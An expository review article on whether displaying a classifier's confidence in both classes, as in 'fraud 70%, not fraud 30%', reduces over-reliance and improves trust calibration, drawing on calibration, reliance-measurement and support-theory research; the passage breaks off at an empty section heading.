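# Showing users a classifier's confidence in both classes: effects on over-reliance and trust calibration

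## How a classifier reports confidence and how reliance on it is measured

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into fixed classes, such as card payments into "fraud" and "not fraud". When a person makes the final decision, the classifier is a decision aid. For example, a bank analyst looks at a payment and the classifier's output, then decides whether to block the card. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to a class for one case. The output is usually a one-class display, which gives the confidence in the predicted class only, such as "fraud, 70%". A both-class display also gives the confidence in the alternative class, which is the class the model did not predict, as in "fraud 70%, not fraud 30%".

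Designers who propose the second version expect analysts to notice the doubt and follow wrong advice less often. Experiments can test this, but readers can easily misread the results unless they know where the percentages come from and what experimenters count as over-reliance.

### From scores to percentages

Many classifiers, neural networks among them, first compute a raw score for each class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, a case with scores z₁ to z_K for K classes gets this probability for class k:

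$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. If the score for fraud is 0.85 and the score for not fraud is 0, the exponentials are about 2.34 and 1, the total is 3.34, and the probabilities are 70% and 30%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5.85 and 5 would give the same probabilities.

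The classifier then predicts the class with the highest probability. With two classes, the larger of two numbers that sum to one cannot be below one half, so the confidence in the predicted class always lies between 50% and 100%. The bottom of the scale, where the model has no preference at all, is 50% and not 0%. With three classes the floor drops to a third, and with ten classes to 10%. (The floor depends on the highest-probability rule. A bank that flags every payment with a fraud probability above 20% can end up with "fraud, 25%" on the screen.)

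In a two-class task, the second confidence figure is just 100% minus the first, so critics call it redundant. With more than two classes, subtraction no longer gives the confidence in each remaining class. If a model gives 70% to one bird species out of ten, the other 30% may all belong to one similar species or may be spread across the other nine. A full-distribution display shows how it is divided by listing the confidence in every class, or in the leading ones.

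### When 70% means 70%

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a model is right in 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% confidence. Guo and colleagues call a model's confidence calibrated if it matches the share of correct predictions at every level of confidence. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To check a model, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

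A classifier's displayed confidence can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, built three versions of an AI adviser that named the city in a photograph. All three were right 70% of the time and differed only in the confidence they displayed.

| Adviser | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
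|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident | 60% | 70% | 10 points too low |
| Calibrated | 70% | 70% | none |
| Overconfident | 80% | 70% | 10 points too high |

Matching average confidence to average accuracy, as in the middle row, is a weaker condition than the one Guo and colleagues set. A model could report 50% confidence in half of its cases and 90% in the other half, and be right in 70% of each half. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but both figures shown to users would be off by 20 percentage points.

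How well classifiers meet the stricter condition varies by model, so a designer has to test the one being used. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated.

The usual calibration tests check only the probability given to the predicted class, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes as a slightly weaker condition than calibration of the whole set of probabilities. Suppose a two-class model outputs "fraud, 70%" and "not fraud, 70%" equally often, and the first is right in 60% of cases and the second in 80%. The model passes the usual test because 70% of all those predictions are right, but an analyst who sees "fraud 70%, not fraud 30%" should be seeing 60% and 40%. Because the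 two figures sum to 100%, one is accurate whenever the other is. With ten classes, however, an accurate figure for the leading class is no evidence about how the model divides the remainder among the other nine, which is the information a full-distribution display adds.

### Trust on paper, reliance in practice

Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and experimenters can measure it as the share of wrong advice that users follow. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right, measured as the share of right advice that users reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses both terms this way. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in each piece of advice tracks the chance that it is right. It is distinct from calibrated confidence, which is a property of the model, and an analyst who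 treats 55% and 95% alike gets little help from even a perfectly calibrated classifier.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so they need different measures. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI means explainable AI, assigns questionnaires to trust and observation to reliance. A common questionnaire is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated it for present-day AI applications and derived a three-item version that predicted people's intention to rely on a system, which is different from actual reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clerk short of time may follow advice she distrusts, and one sure of her own judgement may ignore advice from a system she trusts.

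In the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the rate at which participants adopted the advice ranged from 40% with the unconfident adviser to 70% with the overconfident one. With 42 people in each group, a small difference in trust could have gone undetected, but the difference in behaviour was large. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found similar discrepancies between self-report and behaviour in several other studies. Lower trust scores with a new display therefore do not show that people accept fewer errors. A single rating at the end of a session also cannot measure trust calibration, because it averages over good and bad advice.

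### Answering once or answering twice

In a two-stage experiment, the participant answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this design to older research on human advice, where a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then decides. In a one-stage experiment, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a two-stage procedure and 4 used a one-stage procedure; some used both.

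The first answer makes the two-stage design informative. In a two-class task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives the eight patterns laid out in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026). In half of them, the first answer already matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these cases can't show reliance, because a person who agrees with the AI both before and after seeing the advice may have ignored it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes these cases by defining reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that human and AI disagree.

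When a participant's initial answer differs from the AI's, switching helps if the advice is right and hurts if it is wrong. The switch fraction is the share of these disagreements in which participants change to the AI's answer. It does not separate good switches from bad ones, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of disagreements with wrong advice in which participants switch, and under-reliance as the share of disagreements with right advice in which they do not. If participants answer in probabilities, the weight of advice gives a finer measure of how far they move toward the AI's estimate. An analyst who first puts the chance of fraud at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5.

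A one-stage experiment can measure final accuracy and how often participants agree with right and with wrong advice, but it can't measure switching. Campagner and colleagues classify such measures as agreement rather than reliance, because a participant who repeats the AI's error might have made it alone. This objection matters less when comparing two displays. If participants are randomly assigned to a display, both groups should make about the same number of errors on their own, so any difference beyond sampling error in how often they accept wrong advice comes from the display.

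The two-stage design also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues mention that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many workplaces nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's output appears. They also re-plotted data from an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that used both procedures. Participants who answered first followed the advice less often than those who saw it straight away, and their final answers were less accurate. Over-reliance rates from two-stage studies are therefore a poor benchmark for rates from one-stage studies.

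All of these measures require a discrete answer and a known truth. They suit a classifier that outputs "fraud" or "not fraud", but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fail for conversations with chatbots.

### One hundred judgements

Suppose an analyst makes 100 two-class judgements with advice that is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. With the old display, she follows 60 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. With a new display and a comparable set of cases, she follows 50 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones.

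| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 18 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 14% | 29% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 72% | 68% |

In a two-class task, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. With the old display, she followed 60 right recommendations and rejected 12 wrong ones, so her accuracy was 72%. With the new display, she followed 50 and rejected 18, for an accuracy of 68%. Her over-reliance fell by a third, but her accuracy dropped from slightly above the classifier's own 70% to slightly below it. A drop in over-reliance alone therefore does not show that a display is better, since an analyst who rejected every recommendation would have zero over-reliance and 30% accuracy.

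*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some interventions reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, such as cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they accept advice. Experimenters do not always report both. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance under those names, though some of the others captured the same behaviour with different measures.

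Accuracy also can't show which display is better, because it weights all errors equally. With the new display, the analyst follows wrong advice 6 fewer times but rejects right advice 10 more times. If following wrong advice does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as rejecting right advice, the bank should prefer the new display despite her lower accuracy.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from a general readiness to follow advice. Its usual measure of that ability, d′, is the difference between the follow rates for right and wrong advice after both are converted to standard normal scores. This analyst's d′ is 0.81 with the old display and 0.82 with the new one, so her ability has barely changed. She has become less willing to follow any advice, and because most of the advice is right, she does worse overall.

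The measured size of the effect depends on how over-reliance is defined. Suppose that in 8 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, the analyst had made the same mistake in her first answer and kept it under both displays. In the other 22 cases, she switched to the wrong advice 10 times with the old display and 4 times with the new one. A two-stage study that counts only cases where her first answer differed from the advice would report that over-reliance fell from 45% to 18%, while the table, which counts all 30 cases, shows a fall from 60% to 40%. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice more often than the AI is right. By that definition, the analyst over-relied with the old display, when she followed 78% of advice that was 70% accurate, and under-relied with the new one, when she followed 62%.

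A design can also appear to improve reliance when it only makes people more willing to follow the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied written explanations, not probabilities. Adding explanations raised the overall share of cases in which participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without (40.0%). The explanations had made them somewhat more likely to follow the AI, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise the overall share.

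## The case for showing confidence in both classes

A both-class display gives an analyst a figure she might not bother to work out. "Fraud, 70%" already implies a 30% chance that the case is not fraud, but "fraud 70%, not fraud 30%" shows it to her directly. The display is also easy to add, because a two-class model already produces both probabilities. The bank needs no second model and no explanation technique that might misdescribe how the first one works. The extra line is worth the screen space if it helps analysts catch even a few wrong recommendations without making them reject many right ones.

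The second figure could have this effect in three ways. It could draw the analyst's attention to a class she would otherwise ignore. It could make her notice the chance of error, which "fraud, 70%" leaves unstated. And when one kind of error is much worse than the other, it could help her see that she should base her decision on the less likely class. These explanations predict benefits in different cases, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

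### Who has proposed it

Software that screens job applicants can describe the same person as a 90% chance of hiring someone worse or a 10% chance of hiring someone as good or better. Recruiters may prefer an applicant described in the first way, which psychologists call a framing effect. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) suggests that tools show both frames, or the same frame for everyone, so that framing doesn't disadvantage some applicants. He proposed this for fairness, not to reduce over-reliance, but the table he built for his own experiment is a both-class display, with "probability of success" next to "probability of failure". It did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI.

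Guidelines for designers are more general. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the advice that Apple, Google and Microsoft publish, and its categories include "confidence" and "multiple options". AI Open Guidelines, an online digest, lists "N-best alternatives" (the model's top few answers) as one way to show confidence, along with numbers and broad categories. A designer could cite either source in support of a both-class display, but showing alternatives is mostly useful where users can't guess what they are. The same limit applies to a finding in *Communicating Model Uncertainty Over Space*, from PAIR, a Google group that studies how people use AI. When a model was unsure about an area of tissue, pathologists especially wanted to know which other classes the area might belong to, which amounts to a request for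 a full-distribution display when there are several classes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, match common biases in medical diagnosis with display features that might reduce them. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. To reduce it, they recommend showing the doctor the patient's findings before the model's probabilities, because a doctor who starts from a diagnosis may look only for findings that fit it. They also suggest showing how common each diagnosis is. They do not recommend showing the confidence in every outcome as a remedy for confirmation bias, and a both-class display at the top of the screen goes against their recommended order just as a one-class display does.

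Their sessions with 14 hospital clinicians give some support to that rule. Most formed their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, which they then wanted to see as a source of alternatives. After finding the system accurate on his first patient, one clinician started with its predicted risks on the second and reached wrong diagnoses. The tool listed risks for several diseases, so he made these errors despite seeing more than one probability. This is a single anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that people use alternatives just because they can see them.

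A more radical criticism is that AI support should rely less on recommendations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, describes a growing number of researchers who hold this view. One of them, Miller, argues that recommendations take control away from decision makers and do not fit the way people decide. A both-class display only slightly addresses this criticism. It also shows the rejected answer, but the larger number still works as a recommendation.

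### The predicted class as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or number one sees. An analyst who reads "fraud, 70%" may start by looking for signs of fraud, such as a foreign merchant or a purchase at 3 a.m. Such signs are easy to find, so she may block the card without checking whether the customer bought a plane ticket the week before. On this account, adding "not fraud, 30%" helps mainly because the words "not fraud" remind her to look for another explanation.

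Some evidence suggests that AI advice acts as an anchor. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, who compared people who saw the AI's advice straight away with people who first decided alone. Deciding first, which would weaken an anchor, brought reliance closer to the level that would have earned participants the most. But it did not necessarily help them recognize when the AI's judgment was better than their own.

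The classic evidence that considering contrary reasons helps comes from research on people's confidence in their own answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers two-answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the control condition, participants chose an answer and stated the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that it was correct. In the other condition, the same people first filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason. The researchers asked them to spend about three minutes on each question.

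Listing reasons made participants' confidence considerably more accurate. The 68 people in the analysis were overconfident in the control condition, as people usually are in such tests. After they listed reasons, most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which they gave a probability of 0.9 or more.

That experiment could not show which reasons had helped, so Koriat and colleagues ran another with 200 people. Participants chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated their confidence.

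| Reasons written down | People | Effect on the accuracy of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | None |
| One against the chosen answer | 66 | Significant improvement |
| One for and one against | 68 | Slight improvement, not significant |

The first row suggests that people think of supporting reasons without help. Writing contrary reasons did help, but people found it hard. The researchers excluded 11 people from that group's main analysis for writing mostly supporting reasons, but the result held with them included.

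The last row is a problem for the both-class display because the instructions to this group also covered both answers. Koriat and colleagues had expected an improvement here. They noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the contrary one often just qualified the supporting one. They also tested another 44 people, who gave a reason for each answer before choosing, and again found no improvement. Since asking people for reasons on both sides did so little, showing them confidence in both classes may do even less.

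Koriat and colleagues speculate that asking people for the probability that their answer is *incorrect* might lead them to consider reasons against it. A display that shows "not fraud, 30%" might help in a similar way, because it also presents the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong. But they did not test the idea, and reading a probability takes less effort than estimating one.

In the first experiment, the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer correlated 0.66 with confidence, while the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer did not correlate with it. The researchers suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still judge each question by the supporting evidence. If a both-class display worked this way, analysts would follow both right and wrong advice less often without getting better at telling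 them apart, like the analyst in the earlier example of 100 judgements.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) came somewhat closer to testing a display. Its two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite possibility either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made that possibility more salient. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The materials are more relevant here because a both-class display also makes something salient without giving instructions.

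Presenting both sides may not be enough, however. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an earlier experiment by Lord and colleagues in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment evaluated two studies with opposing results. Afterwards, both groups said they held their original views more strongly. Later studies confirmed that people report this change but did not find it when they measured attitudes directly.

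Later research gives moderate support to the general strategy of considering the opposite. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports abundant laboratory evidence, mostly from students, that it reduces overconfidence, confirmation bias and hindsight bias. The effects can be small and uneven. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a test on people who had seen a high anchor before they rated a supplier. Those who considered the opposite gave the supplier 5.75 for cost, compared with 6.21 among those who did not, and put the chance that they would use it again at 68%, compared with 74%. The two groups' ratings for service did not differ significantly. The paper counts the differences in cost rating and likelihood of reuse as significant, but they reach the usual 5% level only on a one-sided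 test.

There is a wide gap between any of these procedures and a percentage on a screen. Koriat's participants had to generate reasons. In other techniques, people read reasons that someone else has written. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares the two approaches: one group writes at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while another receives three and then spends time considering them and thinking of more. A both-class display neither asks for an argument nor supplies one. It can only prompt the analyst to look for one herself, and she may well read "not fraud, 30%" and move on. (Designers can add explanations for both answers, but that is a different proposal.)

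If anchoring is the main problem, analysts with a both-class display should spend more time on the evidence for the alternative class, and they should catch more errors mainly in cases where the file contains such evidence. The benefit should also be smaller in two-stage experiments, where participants consider the case before they see the advice. If the benefit comes from being reminded of the alternative, "fraud, 70%; could also be not fraud" should work about as well as two percentages. But people may not need much of a reminder when the only alternative to fraud is not fraud. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, makes that doubt more precise.

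### Stating the chance of error

With two classes, the confidence in the alternative class is also the chance that the prediction is wrong. One-class displays usually show only the chance that it is right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They read that the model's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people. Someone who read "7 times out of 10" had to work out that the model was wrong the other three times.

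Users who see a classifier's confidence in one of two classes can work out its confidence in the other by subtraction, but they may not think to do so. Sánchez Olszewski argues that although a 90% success rate implies a 10% failure rate, the equivalence "is not immediately apparent to individuals". He bases this on Daniel Kahneman's principle "What You See Is All There Is", which holds that people concentrate on the information in front of them and neglect what it implies. In one study he cites, by Buda and Charnov, people who read that 85% of employees were satisfied with a job were more willing to accept it than people who read that 15% were dissatisfied.

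He also cites work by Kreiner and Gamliel, who reduced the framing effect by drawing people's attention to the unstated half of the description. This is probably the best psychological evidence for the both-class display, because the display also states the complement so that people don't react to only half of the information. In one respect, it is more relevant than the research on contrary reasons, because people benefit without having to think up an argument.

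The argument is weakest in assuming that framing biases users of decision aids. Sánchez Olszewski mentions an experiment by Brown and Jones in which framing did not affect reliance on a decision aid, and one by Huerta and colleagues in which the framing of an automated report affected Mexican participants' intention to investigate fraud but not American participants'. He suspects that details about the case draw attention away from the wording of the advice. A fraud analyst has plenty of such details, and if the wording of one confidence figure does not sway her, there is no framing effect for a second figure to correct.

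Another argument for stating the chance of error is that it makes differences between high confidences easier to see. Confidences of 90% and 95% look almost the same, but the chances of error are 10% and 5%, so the first prediction is twice as likely to be wrong. Most of an accurate model's predictions may fall in this high range. Stating the chance of error also makes miscalibration more serious. If a model displays 80% confidence but is right in only 70% of such cases, the displayed confidence is about 14% too high in relative terms, while the displayed chance of error, 20% instead of 30%, is a third too low.

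If this explanation is right, the effect of showing both classes should depend on the confidence level. "Fraud 55%, not fraud 45%" should make an analyst much more cautious, while "fraud 97%, not fraud 3%" may reassure her. She would then reject more of the advice that is likely to be wrong and keep following the rest, so her trust would be better calibrated rather than just lower. The explanation also implies that a one-class display reading "fraud, wrong 3 times out of 10" should work as well as one showing both classes. An experiment that compared a both-class display only with "fraud, 70%" could not show whether the benefit came from showing both classes or from stating the error.

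### When errors have unequal costs

Even a doctor with no bias needs to know the probability of each outcome and how much harm each error would do, and the predicted class alone may lead to the wrong decision. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Wang and colleagues note that knowing these probabilities can inform users about expected utility, but they do not apply this to a two-class display.

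Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into "benign" and "cancer", and a doctor decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. A missed cancer costs four times as much as a needless referral. If the chance of cancer is *p* and a needless referral costs 1 unit, then the expected cost of sending the patient home is 4*p*, and the expected cost of a referral is 1 − *p*. The doctor should refer when

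$$4p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+4} = 20\%$$

| One-class display | Chance of cancer | Expected cost of sending home | Expected cost of referral | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | Send home |
| Benign, 85% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.85 | Send home |
| Benign, 75% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | Refer |
| Benign, 60% | 40% | 1.60 | 0.60 | Refer |
| Cancer, 60% | 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | Refer |

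A doctor who sees "benign, 75%" should refer the patient, because the unstated 25% confidence in "malignant" is above the 20% threshold, even though the display sounds reassuring. The same is true whenever the display gives "benign" with a confidence between 50% and 80%. The worse a missed cancer is compared with a needless referral, the wider this range becomes. It extends to 90% if a missed cancer is 9 times as bad, and to 95% if it is 19 times as bad.

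A doctor who knows all this can use a one-class display well if she remembers to refer every lesion with less than 80% confidence in "benign". A both-class display helps if she thinks of the threshold as a chance of cancer, which is more natural for a dangerous disease. But a screen that showed only the chance of cancer for every patient, such as "cancer, 25%" or "cancer, 60%", would help her just as much. This is Sánchez Olszewski's other option, using the same frame for everyone. Unequal harm from the two kinds of error is a good reason to show the probability of the more harmful outcome, but a weaker reason to show both figures.

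A hospital could also apply the 20% threshold in the software and show only "refer" or "do not refer". That works if each kind of error does the same harm to every patient. For a frail patient, the procedures that follow a referral may be riskier. If a needless referral does 2 units of harm and a missed cancer does 4, the threshold rises to 2/(2+4), or about 33%, and a 25% chance of cancer no longer justifies referral. A doctor can make this adjustment only if the software shows the probability.

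The probability has to be accurate near the threshold, though. If a model displays "benign 85%, cancer 15%" for lesions that are cancerous 25% of the time, the doctor will compare 15% with her threshold and send home patients she should refer, and the cancer figure will make those wrong decisions look calculated.

This explanation also implies that the second figure should improve decisions only when missing the less likely outcome is the more harmful error. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and following the predicted class is already the best policy. Many experiments would not detect the benefit even if it were real, because participants only have to name the class. A participant asked "benign or cancer?" should answer "benign" when the classifier is 75% confident in that class, however harmful a missed cancer would be. To detect the benefit, researchers have to ask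 participants what action they would take and tell them how harmful each error is.

A better decision can score worse on the usual measures of reliance and accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model displays "benign, 75%" for each of 100 patients, and a missed cancer does four times as much harm as a needless referral. If the doctor follows the model every time, she misses 25 cancers, which is as harmful as 100 needless referrals. If she refers everyone, she makes 75 needless referrals, which is a quarter less harm. But an experimenter who treats each referral as a rejection of the model's advice would record that under-reliance rose from 0% to 100% and accuracy fell from 75% to 25%.

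## The case that a second number adds nothing or does harm

With two classes, the second figure is always 100% minus the first, so any rule an analyst could apply to the second can be restated for a display that shows only the first. For users who reason by probability, the second figure changes no decision and gives them more to read.

Designers who favour showing the second number can accept this argument but reply that users may not work out the second number from the first, or may give it too little weight if they do. Whether this reply holds depends on how people treat an unmentioned alternative, which is a central question in support theory.

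### What people do with an unmentioned alternative

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In an example from Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, people generally judge "death due to an accident" less probable than a description that lists traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution "or any other accident", though both cover the same deaths.

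"Support" is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for a description. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If A has a support of 6 and B has 4, the judged probability is 60% for A and 40% for B. The two judgements always sum to 100%. Suppose B is a catch-all such as "some other species", and someone then lists the species. The list reminds people of species they had overlooked and draws attention to the ones they had thought of, so the support for B might rise from 4 to 6. The judged probability of A then falls to 50% without any new evidence.

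Redelmeier, Tversky and colleagues tested both predictions in medicine. They told 149 medical students about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay, and half the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The researchers also divided the same patient's future into four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years, and asked each of 52 expert physicians to judge the probability of one outcome. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%.

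The students' estimates support the objection that a second number is redundant. One group judged survival and the other judged death. If people neglected the outcome they weren't asked about, each group would have overestimated the one it judged, and the two estimates would have added up to well over 100%. They didn't, so the students who judged only survival seem to have allowed for death without a reminder.

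When there were more alternatives, reminding people of them changed their estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other group's list named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, describe the same process, in which people who lump the alternatives together see less evidence for them and overrate the possibility they are judging.

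Longer lists can also change what people do. In another test, 148 medical students read about a woman with fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four other conditions, 32% did.

Support theory therefore predicts that a second figure will do little in a two-class task, but that showing the full distribution may do much more in a task with many classes. In the earlier bird example, a one-class display lumps nine of the ten species together, and a full distribution separates them. Adding "Not fraud, 30%" does not divide the alternative to fraud into specific possibilities. To do that, a designer would have to list innocent explanations, such as a holiday, an expensive present or a relative using the card, but a two-class model does not estimate their probabilities.

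Applying the theory to displays takes some extrapolation, because the doctors and students made their own estimates from case notes, whereas a classifier's user reads an estimate the model has already made. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues also found experimentally that people's judgements of two alternatives sometimes sum to more or less than one, and they extended the theory to allow for this.

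### When both answers feel likely

The best evidence for the defenders' reply is Windschitl's (2000) *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*. He argues that the percentages people give for two possible outcomes sum to 100% because the percentage scale reminds them that the numbers should. How certain people feel, and how they act, may follow a different pattern.

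In Windschitl's first experiment, 440 students read several scenarios, including one about two candidates for a political award. Both candidates looked strong in one version and weak in the other. Some students rated each candidate's chances in percentages, and others chose from 11 phrases that ran from "impossible" to "certain". The percentages for the two candidates summed to 105% on average when both were strong and 99% when both were weak. On the verbal scale, which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10, the total was 12.4 for the strong pair and 10.3 for the weak pair. The students who answered in words apparently felt that both strong candidates were likely to win, though only one could.

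His second experiment tested whether this affects decisions. It used descriptions of two people:

- Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description fitted both jobs.
- Pat was either a schoolteacher or a librarian, and his description fitted neither.

Half of the 372 students imagined betting five dollars on either "Sally is a politician" or "Pat is an elementary school teacher". The other half chose between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian". If students' certainty about each person's two possible jobs summed to one, anyone who preferred Sally in the first pair would have preferred Pat in the second, and the bets would have split about evenly overall. But 70.4% of the students who bet straight away chose Sally. They seem to have judged how well the description fitted the job named in the bet and neglected the other job.

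Some students had to give a percentage for each of the four jobs before they bet. Of these students, 57.5% chose Sally, a significant reduction but still more than half. Among students whose percentages summed to exactly 100% for each person, 63.6% chose Sally if they bet first and 50.0% if they gave percentages first.

People can neglect one of only two possibilities, and putting numbers on both can change their decisions. A fraud analyst might be in a similar position with a file that contains strong signs of fraud and an equally good innocent explanation. But Windschitl's students worked out the numbers themselves, which probably made them compare the evidence for both jobs more than reading a display would. The experiment also had no group that gave a percentage for only one job per person. On Windschitl's account, the percentage scale itself reminds people of the alternative, so the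 "70%" in a one-class display may already provide most of the benefit of showing both numbers.

### Two figures that must sum to 100%

Softmax divides 100% among the classes a model was trained on, leaving nothing for anything else. Designers who use it this way assume that the training data included every class the model will encounter, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, note that conventional models can give something entirely new a familiar label with high confidence. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might label a squirrel "cat 90%, dog 10%". A user who sees both figures could easily assume that cat and dog are the only possibilities.

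In fraud detection, every payment is either fraudulent or not, but a payment can still be unlike anything in the training data, for example because it comes from a payment app that launched last week. Users can't tell this from the display.

A display of "fraud 50%, not fraud 50%" can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, because softmax gives 50/50 for any two equal scores, whether high or low. The model may have learned from thousands of similar payments, half of them fraudulent. The 50% is then accurate, and the analyst needs information from outside the model, such as a call to the customer. Or the model may have learned from no similar payments, in which case the figure has no basis and she should ignore it. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. An unfamiliar payment can also produce 97% and 3%, which would make the model's lack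 of relevant data even harder to notice.

Defenders can fairly reply that a one-class display has the same defect, because its single figure comes from the same calculation. Some newer models try to detect unfamiliar cases and lower their confidence. With only two classes, however, confidence in the likelier class cannot fall below 50%, so an unfamiliar case will look like a balanced one. A better model would keep some probability for "none of these". For the squirrel, it could show "cat 20%, dog 15%, neither 65%", and the extra figures would give the user information she could not get by subtraction. For fraud, where "neither" makes no sense, the bank would need a separate warning that the payment is unusual.

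An experiment by Harris and colleagues shows that a general signal of doubt explains little. The 130 participants checked a cat-and-dog classifier's labels on sets of 15 pictures, with 18 seconds for each set. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant less. Every set contained five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. The wrong labels were on pictures of cats and dogs for one group and of squirrels and other small mammals for the other.

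Participants in the squirrel group said they understood better how the model worked (3.18 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Those in the other group guessed at reasons for the low confidence, such as the lighting or the breed. But the squirrel group corrected fewer errors per set (4.25 against 4.57), though the researchers call the difference small and possibly spurious. The experiment varied the kind of error, not the display. Squirrels are also easy to recognize, while a fraud analyst can't as easily tell that a payment is unlike the data the model was trained on, so she needs a warning more.

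### Doubt that lowers all reliance

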